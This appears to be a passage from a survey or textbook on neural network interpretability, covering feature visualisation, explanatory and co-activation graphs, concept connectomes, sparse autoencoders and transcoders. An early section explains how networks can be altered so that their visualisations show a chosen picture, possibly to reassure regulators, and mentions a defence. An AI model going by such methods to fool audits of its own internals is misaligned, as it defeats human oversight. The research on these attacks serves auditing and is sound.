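Their first alteration exploits the fact that the optimisation starts from noise and never passes through anything resembling a photograph. Take a unit with activation F that responds to feathers and another with activation D that responds to doughnuts. Geirhos and his co-authors added a small classifier whose output E is 1 for photographs and 0 for noise or optimised pictures. They then combined the three outputs, using a large constant k:

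B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Suppose that k = 100, D = 3 and F = 7. On a photograph, E is 1, so B is max(0, 3 − 100) = 0 and C is 7. The new unit's activation A is then 7, the same as the feather unit's. During optimisation, E is 0, so B is 3 and C is max(0, 7 − 100) = 0. A is then 3, the same as the doughnut unit's. The new unit therefore acts as a feather detector on every photograph, but gradient ascent produces a picture of a doughnut.

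The researchers used this method to give every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet the picture of a different unit. With a small modification, they could also make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier sometimes makes mistakes.

Their second alteration needs no classifier. Optimised pictures usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers therefore added units that stay at zero on all photographs but control the optimisation once activations exceed the range photographs produce. In a ResNet-50, this made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

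Someone who inspects the network's structure could find these additions. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) showed in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that an attacker can manipulate the picture without changing that structure. Their method trains the network further to keep its activations on real images close to their original values, while changing how a unit responds to the unnatural images that the optimisation passes through. The optimisation then leads to a picture of the attacker's choice.

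The method worked almost perfectly on small networks but less exactly on larger ones. When the target was a dalmatian with a tennis ball, the picture from a ResNet-50 showed the eyes, the fur and the green of the ball, but not the original composition. Bareeva and her co-authors also report a simple defence that recovers what the unit really responds to.

These attacks matter most when a network's owner has something to hide. A company might alter a network so that its pictures reassure a regulator while its behaviour stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues say this may rarely be plausible, but conclude that outside auditors should not rely on the pictures. Looking at top-activating photographs instead does not give complete protection. Bareeva and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and co-authors in which further training also changed which photographs activated a unit most.

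### How ordinary networks process the pictures

Nobody tampers with most networks, so it matters more whether something similar happens by accident. Geirhos and colleagues checked this in an unaltered GoogLeNet. They reasoned that if a picture for the class "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units across the network's layers as a photograph of a cat does.

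For each layer, they recorded the activations for photographs and for optimised pictures of classes, and measured how well the two sets correlated. They then put the result on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of two different classes. As an invented example, suppose that in some layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.50, a cat and an aeroplane at 0.30, and a cat photograph and the cat picture at 0.32. The score is

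(0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1

In the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, the scores were close to 0, meaning that the cat picture was about as similar to a cat photograph as a pizza photograph is. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and his co-authors conclude that the pictures do not explain how networks process natural images, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. People most need help understanding units in middle layers, but the tests used pictures of whole classes, where the right answer is known. The correlation also counts every unit in a layer, so a picture could activate the units for ears and whiskers just as a photograph does and still score badly because it has no sofa or grass in the background and repeats the same ear 20 times. The low scores in the middle layers are still worrying, because these layers contain units that supposedly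 respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain the parts of a cat. VITAL would probably score better, because it is designed to match the activations that photographs produce in intermediate layers.

### What a peak implies about the other activations

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a result about what a viewer can infer from a perfect picture. They assume that the optimiser always finds the true maximum rather than getting stuck on a lower peak. They give the viewer both the image x_max with the highest possible activation and the image x_min with the lowest, along with the activations f_max and f_min. The viewer must then predict the activation f(x) for any other image x.

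There is a trivial way to do this, which is always to guess halfway between f_min and f_max. The guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no method can guarantee anything better. For any unit f and any method of prediction, there is another unit f′ with exactly the same two pictures and the same two activations, for which the prediction p satisfies

maxₓ |f′(x) − p(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

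Units that behave differently can have identical pictures. Suppose two units each take a single number x as input, the amount of bill in the image, from 0 to 1. The first unit's activation rises slowly to 0.01 at x = 0.99, then steeply to 1. The second unit's activation rises steeply to 0.99 at x = 0.01, then slowly to 1. Both units have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, so their pictures are identical. But when half the image is bill, the first unit's activation is about 0.005 and the second's is about 0.995.

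The theorem holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained by minimising their average error, and for functions that only rise or only fall, like the two in the example. A second theorem shows that for these functions the viewer cannot always tell even whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For convex functions, whose graphs curve only upwards, the guaranteed error shrinks from a half to a quarter of the range. The viewer can always predict f(x) exactly only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

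The theorem concerns the worst error over all possible images, most of which look like static, and it allows for units that training may never produce. In practice people do better than this worst case, as the 82% in Borowski's first experiment shows, because they can draw on what they know about photographs and trained networks. But when Zimmermann and colleagues moved to the 99th percentile, scores with optimised pictures fell almost to chance. The participants then had much the same difficulty as the viewer in the theorem, because they knew what activated the unit most and had to guess how it responded to other images. Geirhos and colleagues note that their argument extends to top-activating photographs, because knowing the five or ten highest points of a function also leaves the rest of it unknown.

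### Using the pictures as hypotheses

Defenders of these pictures can fairly point out that Olah and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and recommended combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise researchers to use the pictures to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and to look at real images as well. A picture can suggest an idea that nobody would have had otherwise, as with the diagonal strokes that Szokalski and Modrzejewski found in an image generator.

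A second reply is to show more pictures. Zhu and Cangelosi describe a 2016 method, multifaceted feature visualisation, that makes a separate picture for each kind of image that activates a unit. This helps with units that have several meanings, and the experiments give some support to showing more pictures. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, showing nine strongly activating pictures instead of one, with nine weakly activating ones for contrast, raised the score from about 65% to 72% for optimised pictures and from 73% to 91% for photographs. Additional photographs therefore helped much more than additional optimised pictures. Mixing the two kinds did not help in the covering task.

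The third reply is to test the idea that a picture suggests. SIEVE, which Ji and colleagues published in March 2026, derives names for a unit from real photographs and tests them with generated images. An image counts as a success if it activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the photographs in a reference collection. SIEVE then discards the names with a below-average success rate. Without this step, its average on ResNet-50 would be 73% instead of 86%, and its lead over CLIP-Dissect would shrink by a little under half.

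The same check would work for a guess based on an optimised picture. If the picture suggests "hooked bill", one can generate images of birds with hooked bills and see whether the unit responds. Adding images of birds with straight bills would help show whether the unit responds to any bill.

The check depends on the image generator. SIEVE's success rate was 75% for a network trained on satellite photographs, compared with 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated images looked quite unlike real satellite photographs, so a low rate there may mean that the images are wrong rather than the names. SIEVE also doesn't describe units that lack a clear preference. Ji and colleagues keep only those whose 99th-percentile activation is well above their median, by a factor of 10 in the standard setting.

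Even a correct name does not show that the unit matters to the network's answers. Ji and colleagues tested whether units matter with another intervention, switching them off. One unit in ResNet-50 responded mainly to cats' eyes, and removing it lowered accuracy mostly for cats and their relatives. This connects the unit to the output, which neither an optimised picture nor a generated photograph can do.

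### The strongest picture is not always the clearest

Activation maximisation treats the picture with the highest activation as the best one. The human experiments are evidence against this, because photographs helped people more than optimised pictures did, despite activating units less strongly. A study from May 2026 found the same conflict between activation and helpfulness among optimised pictures of a single target.

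Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used a network that predicts how a person's brain, as measured by a scanner, would respond to a video. They optimised still images to raise the network's prediction for one brain region, rather than one unit, above its average prediction for the rest of the cortex. They did this for seven regions, with five random starting points for each. Neuroscientists already know what these regions respond to most strongly, so the study is a useful test because the pictures can be compared with an independent answer.

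Many of the pictures matched what neuroscientists would expect. Pictures for the early visual areas showed small edges, and those for later areas showed larger curves. Pictures for a region that responds to motion showed streaks, although the images were still. All five pictures for the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, contained facial features. The match was weaker for a region that responds to scenes and buildings, where the pictures showed only sets of straight lines.

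The best optimised picture for the face area had a predicted activation of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.039 for a line drawing. The optimised picture scored about four times as high as the photograph, but people would learn more about what the region responds to from the photograph, so activation doesn't measure how well an image explains the region. Bladon and Bent describe the optimised pictures as super-stimuli, which exceed anything in nature, and not as typical examples. They compared these pictures with only one photograph, so the factor of four is a rough guide.

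The clearest face that Bladon and Bent produced, with a well-defined eye, brow, nose and mouth, was not the picture with the highest activation. High activation can also come from something other than the face. The pictures in the main experiment were grey, and allowing the optimiser to use colour raised the activation slightly, from 0.339 to 0.343. Bladon and Bent found the coloured picture easier to read as a face, but it also had a fine, tinted texture over the face, and they attribute part of its activation to this texture.

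Bladon and Bent recommend making several pictures and choosing a representative one by eye. They alone judged how clear the pictures were, and they replaced one of the five original results in their published grid with the clearest face. This does little harm for the face area, because neuroscientists established its preference by other means. Choosing by eye is riskier with an unfamiliar unit, since a viewer who expects a bill will pick the picture that looks most like one. It would be safer to use the task that Borowski and her co-authors designed, showing each candidate picture to different people and keeping the one that best helps them predict the unit's response to new photographs.

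## How can the parts a network has learned be written out as a graph?

Zhang and colleagues' explanatory graph has a separate node for each pattern in a filter. They designed it to capture what a picture of the filter tends to miss, including the filter's weaker responses. Their method builds the graph automatically from a trained convolutional network and its training images, without labelled parts.

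### Recognising a part without labels

Zhang and colleagues use other filters' responses to tell which peaks in the horse filter's feature map mark parts of the animal and which mark background, such as a fence post. If a peak marks an ear, other filters should respond to neighbouring parts, such as the face. Unlike a fence post and its surroundings, the ear and face stay at about the same displacement from each other, even though they may appear almost anywhere in the image.

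An edge in the graph connects a node to one in the layer above that tends to be active on the same photographs, with the two at a stable displacement from each other. Nodes in high layers usually represent large parts, while those in lower layers represent smaller, simpler shapes, which one can regard as components of the large parts.

For VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, the researchers used the ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth. They split each filter into 40 patterns in the lower two of these layers and 20 in the upper two. Each of the four layers has 512 filters, so the graph has 61,440 nodes.

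### A mixture model of activations

The method treats a filter's feature map as a cloud of points. A unit x at position pₓ contributes

F(x) = β · max(fₓ, 0)

points, where fₓ is its normalised activation and β is a constant that the researchers set to 1. An activation of 3 therefore counts as three points in the same place, and a negative activation counts as none. All positions are coordinates on the original image, so they are comparable between layers.

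The filter's nodes have to account for where the points lie. Each node V spreads probability over the image, most of it near the place where its part should be, and the model adds up the contributions:

P(X | R, θ) = Πₓ [ Σ_V P(V) · P(pₓ | V, R, θ) ]^F(x)

Here X is the feature map, R contains the positions already found for the nodes one layer up, and θ contains the settings the method has to learn. This is a mixture model. The sum includes a dummy node, which absorbs activations that fit none of the parts, such as the one at the fence post. P(V) is the same for every node, so in a filter with 20 ordinary nodes and the dummy node it is 1/21.

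For an ordinary node, the probability depends on its M neighbours V′ in the layer above:

P(pₓ | V, R, θ) = γ · Π_V′ N(pₓ | p_V′ + μ_V − μ_V′, σ²_V′)^(1/M)

The usual positions of the two patterns are μ_V and μ_V′, so μ_V − μ_V′ is the usual displacement from V′ to V. Adding it to p_V′, the position of the upper pattern in this photograph, gives a predicted position for V. N is a normal distribution centred on that prediction with variance σ²_V′, and γ is a scaling constant. For the dummy node, the probability is γτ wherever the point lies, with τ = 0.1.

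Suppose that, leaving out γ, the formula gives 0.3 for an ear node at some position and almost nothing for the filter's other ordinary nodes. The ear node then accounts for 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75% of the activation there, and the dummy node, whose value is 0.1, accounts for 25%. At a position where the formula gives only 0.01 for the ear node, its share falls to 9% and the dummy node's rises to 91%.

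### Predicting where the ear is

Multiplying normal distributions gives another normal distribution, apart from a scaling factor. The predictions from all the neighbours therefore combine into one:

expected position = μ_V + Σ w_V′ (p_V′ − μ_V′), with w_V′ = (1/σ²_V′) / Σ(1/σ²)

Each bracket is the distance and direction that an upper pattern has moved from its usual position.

Take an ear pattern whose usual position is (30, 20), with two neighbours. In a new photograph the first neighbour has moved by (10, 5) and has variance 4, while the second has moved by (6, 2) and has variance 12. The weights are (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75 and 0.25. The predicted shift is

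0.75 · (10, 5) + 0.25 · (6, 2) = (9, 4.25)

so the method expects the ear at (39, 24.25). The first neighbour counts three times as much as the second because its smaller variance means that it keeps a steadier displacement from the ear. The variance of the combined prediction is 6, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/4 and 1/12.

The method then selects the unit with the highest value of F(x) · P(pₓ | V, R, θ). Suppose the feature map has an activation of 3 at (40, 25) and a stronger one, 5, at (46, 30). The weaker activation is close to the expected position, so it keeps 88% of its value and scores about 2.6. The stronger one is about nine units from the expected position, so it keeps only 0.1% and scores about 0.005. The method therefore puts the ear at (40, 25), whereas choosing the filter's highest activation would have put it at (46, 30).

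### Learning from the top down

At the start, the method knows neither the usual positions nor the neighbours. It finds them by expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating which node accounts for each activation and adjusting the nodes to fit these estimates. For each layer of the graph, it proceeds as follows:

1. Give every node a random usual position and no real neighbours.
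2. For every training image, calculate what share of each activation each node accounts for, like the ear node's 75%.
3. Move each node's usual position so that its predictions come closer to the activations it accounts for. Stronger activations have more influence.
4. From the layer above, choose the M = 15 neighbours that make the observed feature maps most probable. The choice is greedy, meaning that the method does not try every combination.
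5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 20 rounds, then locate every node in every image and move down to the next layer.

The method works from the highest layer down because it uses the positions in one layer to predict those in the layer below. The highest layer has no layer above it, so each of its nodes has a single expected position for all images. This works because the researchers crop every photograph to the animal, which puts the heads of similarly posed animals in similar places. The graph would probably still need different nodes for the head of a horse facing left and the head of one facing right.

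### Whether a node keeps to one part

Zhang and colleagues built graphs for VGG-16, two residual networks and the encoder of an image generator, using photographs of 37 animal categories. They chose animals because animals bend and turn, which makes their parts hard to locate.

In one test, human raters judged how consistent the nodes were. For each node and each whole filter, the researchers took the best-matching photographs that together made up 30% of its total score over all images, and asked the raters how many of the marked regions showed the same part. The nodes were more consistent than the filters, which mixed several parts. But the raters saw only the best matches, so the test doesn't show whether a node is equally consistent on the weaker activations that Zhang and colleagues also want to explain.

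Their second test needs no raters. If a node always marks the same part, its distance from a landmark such as the head should not vary much between photographs. The researchers measured the distances from the node's position to the labelled head, back and tail, divided them by the image's diagonal, and averaged the three standard deviations (SD):

location instability = [ SD(d_head) + SD(d_back) + SD(d_tail) ] / 3

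For a raw filter, they used the position of its highest activation.

| Network | Raw filters | Graph nodes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 |
| Encoder of the VAE-GAN generator | 0.1944 | 0.1066 |

On an image with a 300-pixel diagonal, the VGG-16 figures correspond to about 42 pixels for raw filters and 19 for nodes. Even a perfect ear detector would score above zero, because the distance from ear to tail changes as an animal moves.

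The comparison favours the graph in two ways. First, the method is biased towards activations near the expected position, so some of the stability comes from the method rather than from what the network has learned. A node that marked the same point in every cropped photograph would score fairly well if the birds were in similar poses. Second, the comparison is between the 500 highest-scoring nodes and the 500 most active filters. For VGG-16, that is less than 1% of the nodes but more than a tenth of the filters, so the selection of nodes was much stricter.

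### Attaching names with an And-Or graph

The nodes of an explanatory graph have no names. To find the head of a bird, someone has to connect the word "head" to the right nodes. Zhang and colleagues did this with an And-Or graph, in which OR nodes choose between alternatives and AND nodes combine components. It has four levels:

1. The named part, such as "head", is an OR node. It takes the template that fits the photograph best.
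2. Each template is an AND node for one appearance of the part, such as a head in profile. It combines many patterns.
3. The patterns are nodes from the explanatory graph. They act as OR nodes, because a pattern can appear at any position in its filter's feature map.
4. The units of the feature maps are at the bottom.

To make a template, a person marks the head on one photograph. The method ranks all the nodes of the explanatory graph by their score on that photograph, lowers the ranking of those far from the marked head, and keeps the top tenth. For VGG-16 this is about 6,100 nodes, so even a simple concept like "head" corresponds to thousands of them. The method also stores each node's displacement from the head. On a new photograph, it locates the nodes, uses the stored displacements to estimate the head's position, and adds up the nodes' scores. It repeats this for every template and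 accepts the position from the one with the highest total.

The researchers used three templates for each category, which required only three marked heads. They then measured the distance between the head's predicted and true positions, normalised so that results are comparable between images.

| Method | CUB birds | VOC Part animals | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph with And-Or graph | 0.0862 | 0.1765 | 0.1250 |
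| And-Or graph with patterns chosen using part labels | 0.0915 | 0.1767 | 0.1344 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.2333 | 0.244 | 0.184 |

On the CUB birds, the error was less than half that of the best method without an And-Or graph. The And-Or graph in the second row, an earlier method from the same group, did almost as well, so much of the lead over the other methods probably comes from the And-Or graph. The earlier method used part labels to take its patterns from the network, while the explanatory graph finds equally good patterns without them.

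The results also varied between animals. For cows in the VOC collection, the error was 0.258, compared with 0.220 for the best other method. On a stricter measure, which counts a head as found only if the predicted and true boxes have an IoU of at least 0.5, the And-Or graph found 20.3% of heads in that collection, compared with 15.5% for the next best method. This measure puts the And-Or graph at a disadvantage because it estimates only the centre of a part, not its size.

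These tests show that the network's activations contain information about where the head is and that the graph makes this information easy to use, but they do not show that the network uses the head to recognise the animal.

### What the explanatory graph leaves out

Zhang and colleagues call their graph a "rough representation" of the network, not an accurate reconstruction. They also write that separating textures from a filter's other patterns is still difficult. This difficulty follows from how the method defines a part. The fur on a horse's flank can activate a filter at dozens of points, none at a fixed displacement from the face. The dummy node probably absorbs these activations, along with those from the background.

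This could mislead someone looking for faults. Suppose a network identifies gulls partly by feather texture and partly by the water behind them. Its graph may still consist of bills, wings and feet, because these are the only patterns the method can describe well. The network would then seem to recognise birds by their anatomy.

The graph also covers parts that hardly affect the network's answer. Zhang and colleagues compared heat maps of their nodes with maps from Grad-CAM, a common attribution method. The Grad-CAM maps concentrated on the animal's most distinctive parts, while the node maps covered the whole animal fairly evenly. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is for listing what the network has encoded, but it is a disadvantage for explaining why the network gave a particular answer. The graph contains no output classes, a gap the group addressed separately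 with a decision tree.

Another weakness is that the researchers set the number of patterns per filter in advance, so the number of nodes indicates little about how many parts a filter detects. A filter in one of the lower layers gets 40 nodes whether it responds to two parts or to 50. If it responds to two, several nodes will probably describe the same part, and if it responds to 50, some parts will have to share a node or go unrepresented.

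Finally, the VGG-16 and residual networks in the tests each recognised only one category. For each category, the researchers took a network trained on ImageNet and trained all its convolutional layers further to tell photographs of that category from background images. A network that only has to separate birds from backgrounds does not need to distinguish a gull from a tern, so its graph may lack the parts that a user of a species classifier would want to see.

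### A graph of units that are active together

Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, built a co-activation graph with one node for every filter, every unit outside the convolutional layers and every output class. An edge between two nodes records how strongly their activations correlate over a set of images. They took the idea from neuroscientists, who study the brain by graphing the statistical dependencies between neurons' activity.

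To build the graph, the researchers run the images through the network and record one activation per node for each image. A filter produces a whole grid of activations, so they take the average. They then calculate Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of nodes. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of images and dᵢ is the difference between the ranks that image i has for the two nodes. Suppose five images have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for one filter and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 for another. Two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Ranks suit this purpose because the relation between two activations need not be a straight line.

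Horta and colleagues kept only edges with a correlation above 0.3. For MobileNetV2, a network they used to sort small photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 collection, this left 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, about 2% of all possible pairs. They then ran the Louvain algorithm, which divides a graph into communities whose members have stronger connections with one another than with the rest. The ten classes fell into three communities:

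- deer, dog and horse
- frog, bird and cat
- aeroplane, ship, truck and automobile

Ten runs produced the same result, and a coarser setting merged the two groups of animals. The class labels don't show which classes are animals, so the division reflects similarities between the images. The communities were also mostly sensible for a network that sorts pictures of clothing, although bags were grouped with sandals, sneakers and ankle boots.

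The graph gives some indication of which classes a network will confuse. Horta (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis*, measured the overlap between the units associated with each pair of classes, dividing the number they share by the number associated with either. The rank correlation between this overlap and the number of mistakes between the two classes was 0.50 for a network that reads handwritten digits and 0.66 for the clothing network. Ten classes make only 45 pairs, so these figures are not very precise. Counting the mistakes would also show which classes the network confuses, but the graph also shows which units those classes share. Horta and colleagues suggest that developers could retrain these units to separate the classes better. Horta later linked the graph to outside knowledge about the classes to generate written explanations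 of mistakes, such as when a network mistook a black tern for an elegant tern.

The co-activation graph is much simpler to build than the explanatory graph, but it loses the positions that the explanatory graph depends on. A feature map with one activation of 9 and eight zeros, which might indicate a bill, has the same average as a map of nine ones, which might indicate a texture. The horse filter also remains a single node, so its meanings stay mixed. Horta and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses information and propose using several nodes for each filter. They also acknowledge that the results depend on the threshold of 0.3, which they chose by trial to remove weak edges without breaking the graph into separate pieces.

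### Co-activation and cause

In both graphs, an edge means that two things tend to occur together, not that one influences the other. A filter for bills and a filter for eyes will correlate strongly over a collection of bird photographs because most birds show both, even if the two filters have no connection in the network.

The difference is especially clear in the explanatory graph, which uses patterns in an upper layer to predict the positions of patterns in the layer below. The network computes the upper layer from the lower one, so the movement of an upper pattern cannot cause a movement below. The ear filter could influence the face filter above it, but the edge between them would look the same if the weight connecting them were zero.

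Testing whether a component matters requires changing it. Horta and colleagues removed units, the nodes of their graphs, one at a time in order of PageRank, a score that is high for nodes with strong connections to other high-scoring nodes. In all three networks, accuracy fell quickly when they started with the highest-ranked units and stayed high for longer when they started with the lowest. Ranking the units by the total weight of their edges was less reliable, and for the clothing network the units with the lowest totals mattered more. The PageRank result suggests that a unit's place in the graph carries information about its importance. But because the researchers removed units and not connections, the result doesn't show whether any particular edge reflects an influence.

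In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu give the edges of their graph a causal meaning. Each node pairs a concept with a unit, or a weighted combination of units, that responds to it. A polysemantic unit can therefore appear in several nodes. The concepts come from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. The hierarchy lets them use concepts that nobody has marked on the images, for example by combining the areas marked "dog" and "cat" into an area for "animal".

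They weight an edge from concept c to concept c′ in a later layer by using a derivative. At each place in the images that shows c′, they calculate whether slightly increasing the activation for c would raise the activation for c′. The weight is

w = (share of these places where it would) − 0.5

so it is positive if the influence is usually positive and zero if it is equally often positive and negative. In a residual network, the edge from "vertebrate" to "placental" (a placental mammal) had a weight of 0.368, which means that the influence was positive in about 87% of places. The edge from "placental" to "animal" had a weight of only 0.061, or 56%. When Massidda and Bacciu assigned concepts at random, the weights averaged zero. A derivative describes only the effect of a very small change, so larger interventions on the edges are a stronger test.

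They also removed whole groups of connected nodes. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scenes, one group contained 27 units that responded to clothing. Removing it reduced accuracy for clothing stores by 8 percentage points and affected only a few classes of scene, most of them related to clothing. Removing only the units for "jersey", the group's most common concept, reduced accuracy for clothing stores by 5 points. The researchers take the difference as evidence that the units belong together, but removing more units would usually do more damage. Removing 27 unrelated units would have been a better comparison.

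Massidda and Bacciu connect two concepts only if a measure based on WordNet rates them as similar. This keeps the graph readable, but it can leave out associations that the network uses. For example, if a network used water to identify a gull, the graph would probably have no edge between the two, because water and gulls are not similar in meaning.

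## How are concept graphs built for transformers?

The explanatory graph relies on properties of convolutional networks that transformers lack. Each node belongs to a filter with a feature map, and edges connect adjacent layers of the graph. A transformer has no such maps, and each layer can use the output of any earlier layer.

A language transformer works much like a vision transformer, but on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of image patches. Researchers call the list of numbers for each token or patch its residual stream. Attention heads, which carry information between positions, and feed-forward layers, also called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), both add their results to the stream:

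r(l+1) = r(l) + Σₕ oₕ(l) + y(l)

Here r(l) is the residual stream at layer l, oₕ(l) is the output of attention head h, and y(l) is the output of the MLP. Layers only add to the stream, so layer 2's output is still part of the sum in layer 10. A graph of a transformer therefore needs edges that skip layers and edges that run from one word or patch to another.

### Concepts as clusters of image regions

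In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) introduced a graph that works for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. They object that the explanatory graph treats filters one at a time, although superposition can spread a concept over many units. They also object that it covers only objects and their parts, not colours or textures, and that its edges have no meaningful weights. In their graph, each node is a typical combination of activations across a whole layer.

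The method takes about 50 photographs of one class, such as "jay", and a selection of layers:

1. Divide each photograph into regions with similar activations in the highest layer. Divide each region again using the layer below, and continue downwards, so that lower layers get smaller regions.
2. Run each region through the network on its own, with the rest of the image blanked out, and average its activations over all positions.
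3. For each layer, cluster these averages over all the photographs. Each sufficiently large cluster becomes a node, and its regions show a viewer what the concept is.
4. Calculate an edge weight for each pair of concepts in different layers.

For an edge from a "branch" concept to a "bird" concept in a later layer, the method first needs a direction that stands for "branch". It trains a linear classifier to separate branch regions from random images and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For every bird region, it then uses a gradient to check whether a small step in the branch direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the centre of the bird cluster. The weight is

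e = (bird regions where it would) / (all bird regions)

If the step helps in 40 of 50 regions, e is 0.8. The method repeats the calculation with random images in place of the branch regions and discards edges that it cannot distinguish from chance. Massidda and Bacciu compute edge weights from a similar count, but their method needs concepts from WordNet, while this one finds its own.

For jays, the last layer analysed in GoogLeNet had one node for blue jays, one for other jays, and two for backgrounds. The bird nodes drew on bird parts in an earlier layer, but also on tree branches and other background. Both the bird nodes and the background nodes had strong edges to the class. A graph for the indigo bunting, a blue songbird in the CUB collection, contained nodes for the colour blue and for branches, both of which an explanatory graph would probably miss.

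Kowal and colleagues also used the graphs to examine mistakes. After a ResNet-50 labelled a tricycle as a rickshaw, they compared regions of the photograph with the concepts in the graphs for both classes. The wheel and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, but the folding hood and the background were closest to rickshaw concepts, starting in the second of the four layers they examined. The hood is a plausible cause of the error, though they did not remove it to check.

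The edge weights show how often one concept contributes to another, but not how much. A concept that contributes slightly in every region gets a weight of 1, while one that contributes a lot in half of them gets 0.5. The weights into a node also don't add up to its activation, so we can't tell what share of the computation is missing. Each graph is specific to one class, and a graph covering every layer took an average of 36 hours to compute on one graphics processor, compared with 15 minutes for four layers.

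### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Clustering assigns each region to a single concept, although one region can show blue feathers, a wing and a branch at the same time. A sparse autoencoder, like those that Yamauchi and colleagues used for their pictures, allows several concepts at once by describing activations as a sum of features. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

a = σ(W_enc x), x̂ = W_dec a

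The encoder W_enc computes the feature activations a from the layer's activations x, with σ setting low values to zero. The decoder W_dec then computes x̂, an approximation of x, from a. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while penalising active features.

Suppose a layer has two units and an autoencoder has three features, whose decoder vectors are (1, 0) for "bill", (0, 1) for "water" and (0.6, 0.8) for "webbed feet". The activations (1.2, 1.6) could come from a bill of strength 1.2 and water of strength 1.6, or from webbed feet of strength 2. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty favours the second because it uses only one feature. This preference lets an autoencoder find more features than a layer has units, but it also builds in an assumption about the network. If the photograph showed a bill over water and no feet, the simpler description would be wrong.

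Autoencoders have another drawback for building graphs. Placing one before an MLP and another after it would make the MLP's input and output readable, but would not show how the MLP computes one from the other. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) put it in *Circuit Tracing*, autoencoders decompose representations rather than computations. A transcoder has the same two parts as an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. It can therefore replace the MLP in the network, and its features become steps in the computation.

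Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones:

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) r(l))

ŷ(l) = Σₖ W_dec(k→l) a(k), for k = 1, …, l

The first equation computes the feature activations in layer l from the residual stream. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The second equation reconstructs the output of the layer's MLP by adding up the contributions of features from that layer and all earlier ones. Each pair of layers has its own decoder, so a feature can contribute differently to each layer.

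Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to minimise

Σₗ ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ(l))

The first sum is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, in which Wᵢ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature i, and c and λ are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very strong feature adds little more to the penalty than a fairly strong one. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features.

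Crossing layers can shorten the paths in a graph. In one example, the model had to name Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path in which Copenhagen features only activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole path with features in layer 1. For a similar prompt about capitals, it reduced the average path between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

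The shorter path is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the layer-by-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it might also happen in the original network, in which case the cross-layer graph is unfaithful here.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. The researchers estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for an open model with 2 billion parameters would take roughly 210 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

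### From Dallas to Austin

Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph to investigate which of these happens.

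The researchers start with a replacement model, in which the trained transcoder replaces all the MLPs. The transcoder's small errors add up from layer to layer, and the best replacement for a smaller test network chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers therefore build a more exact version, the local replacement model, for each prompt.

To do this, they run the original network on the Dallas prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation factors. The attention patterns determine how much information each position takes from each other position. The network divides the residual stream by the normalisation factors to keep its values in a standard range. The local replacement model treats both as fixed numbers. If attention moved 30% of some signal from "Dallas" to the last word, it will always move 30%, whatever the features do. Apart from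 the thresholds inside the features, every remaining step is simple multiplication and addition.

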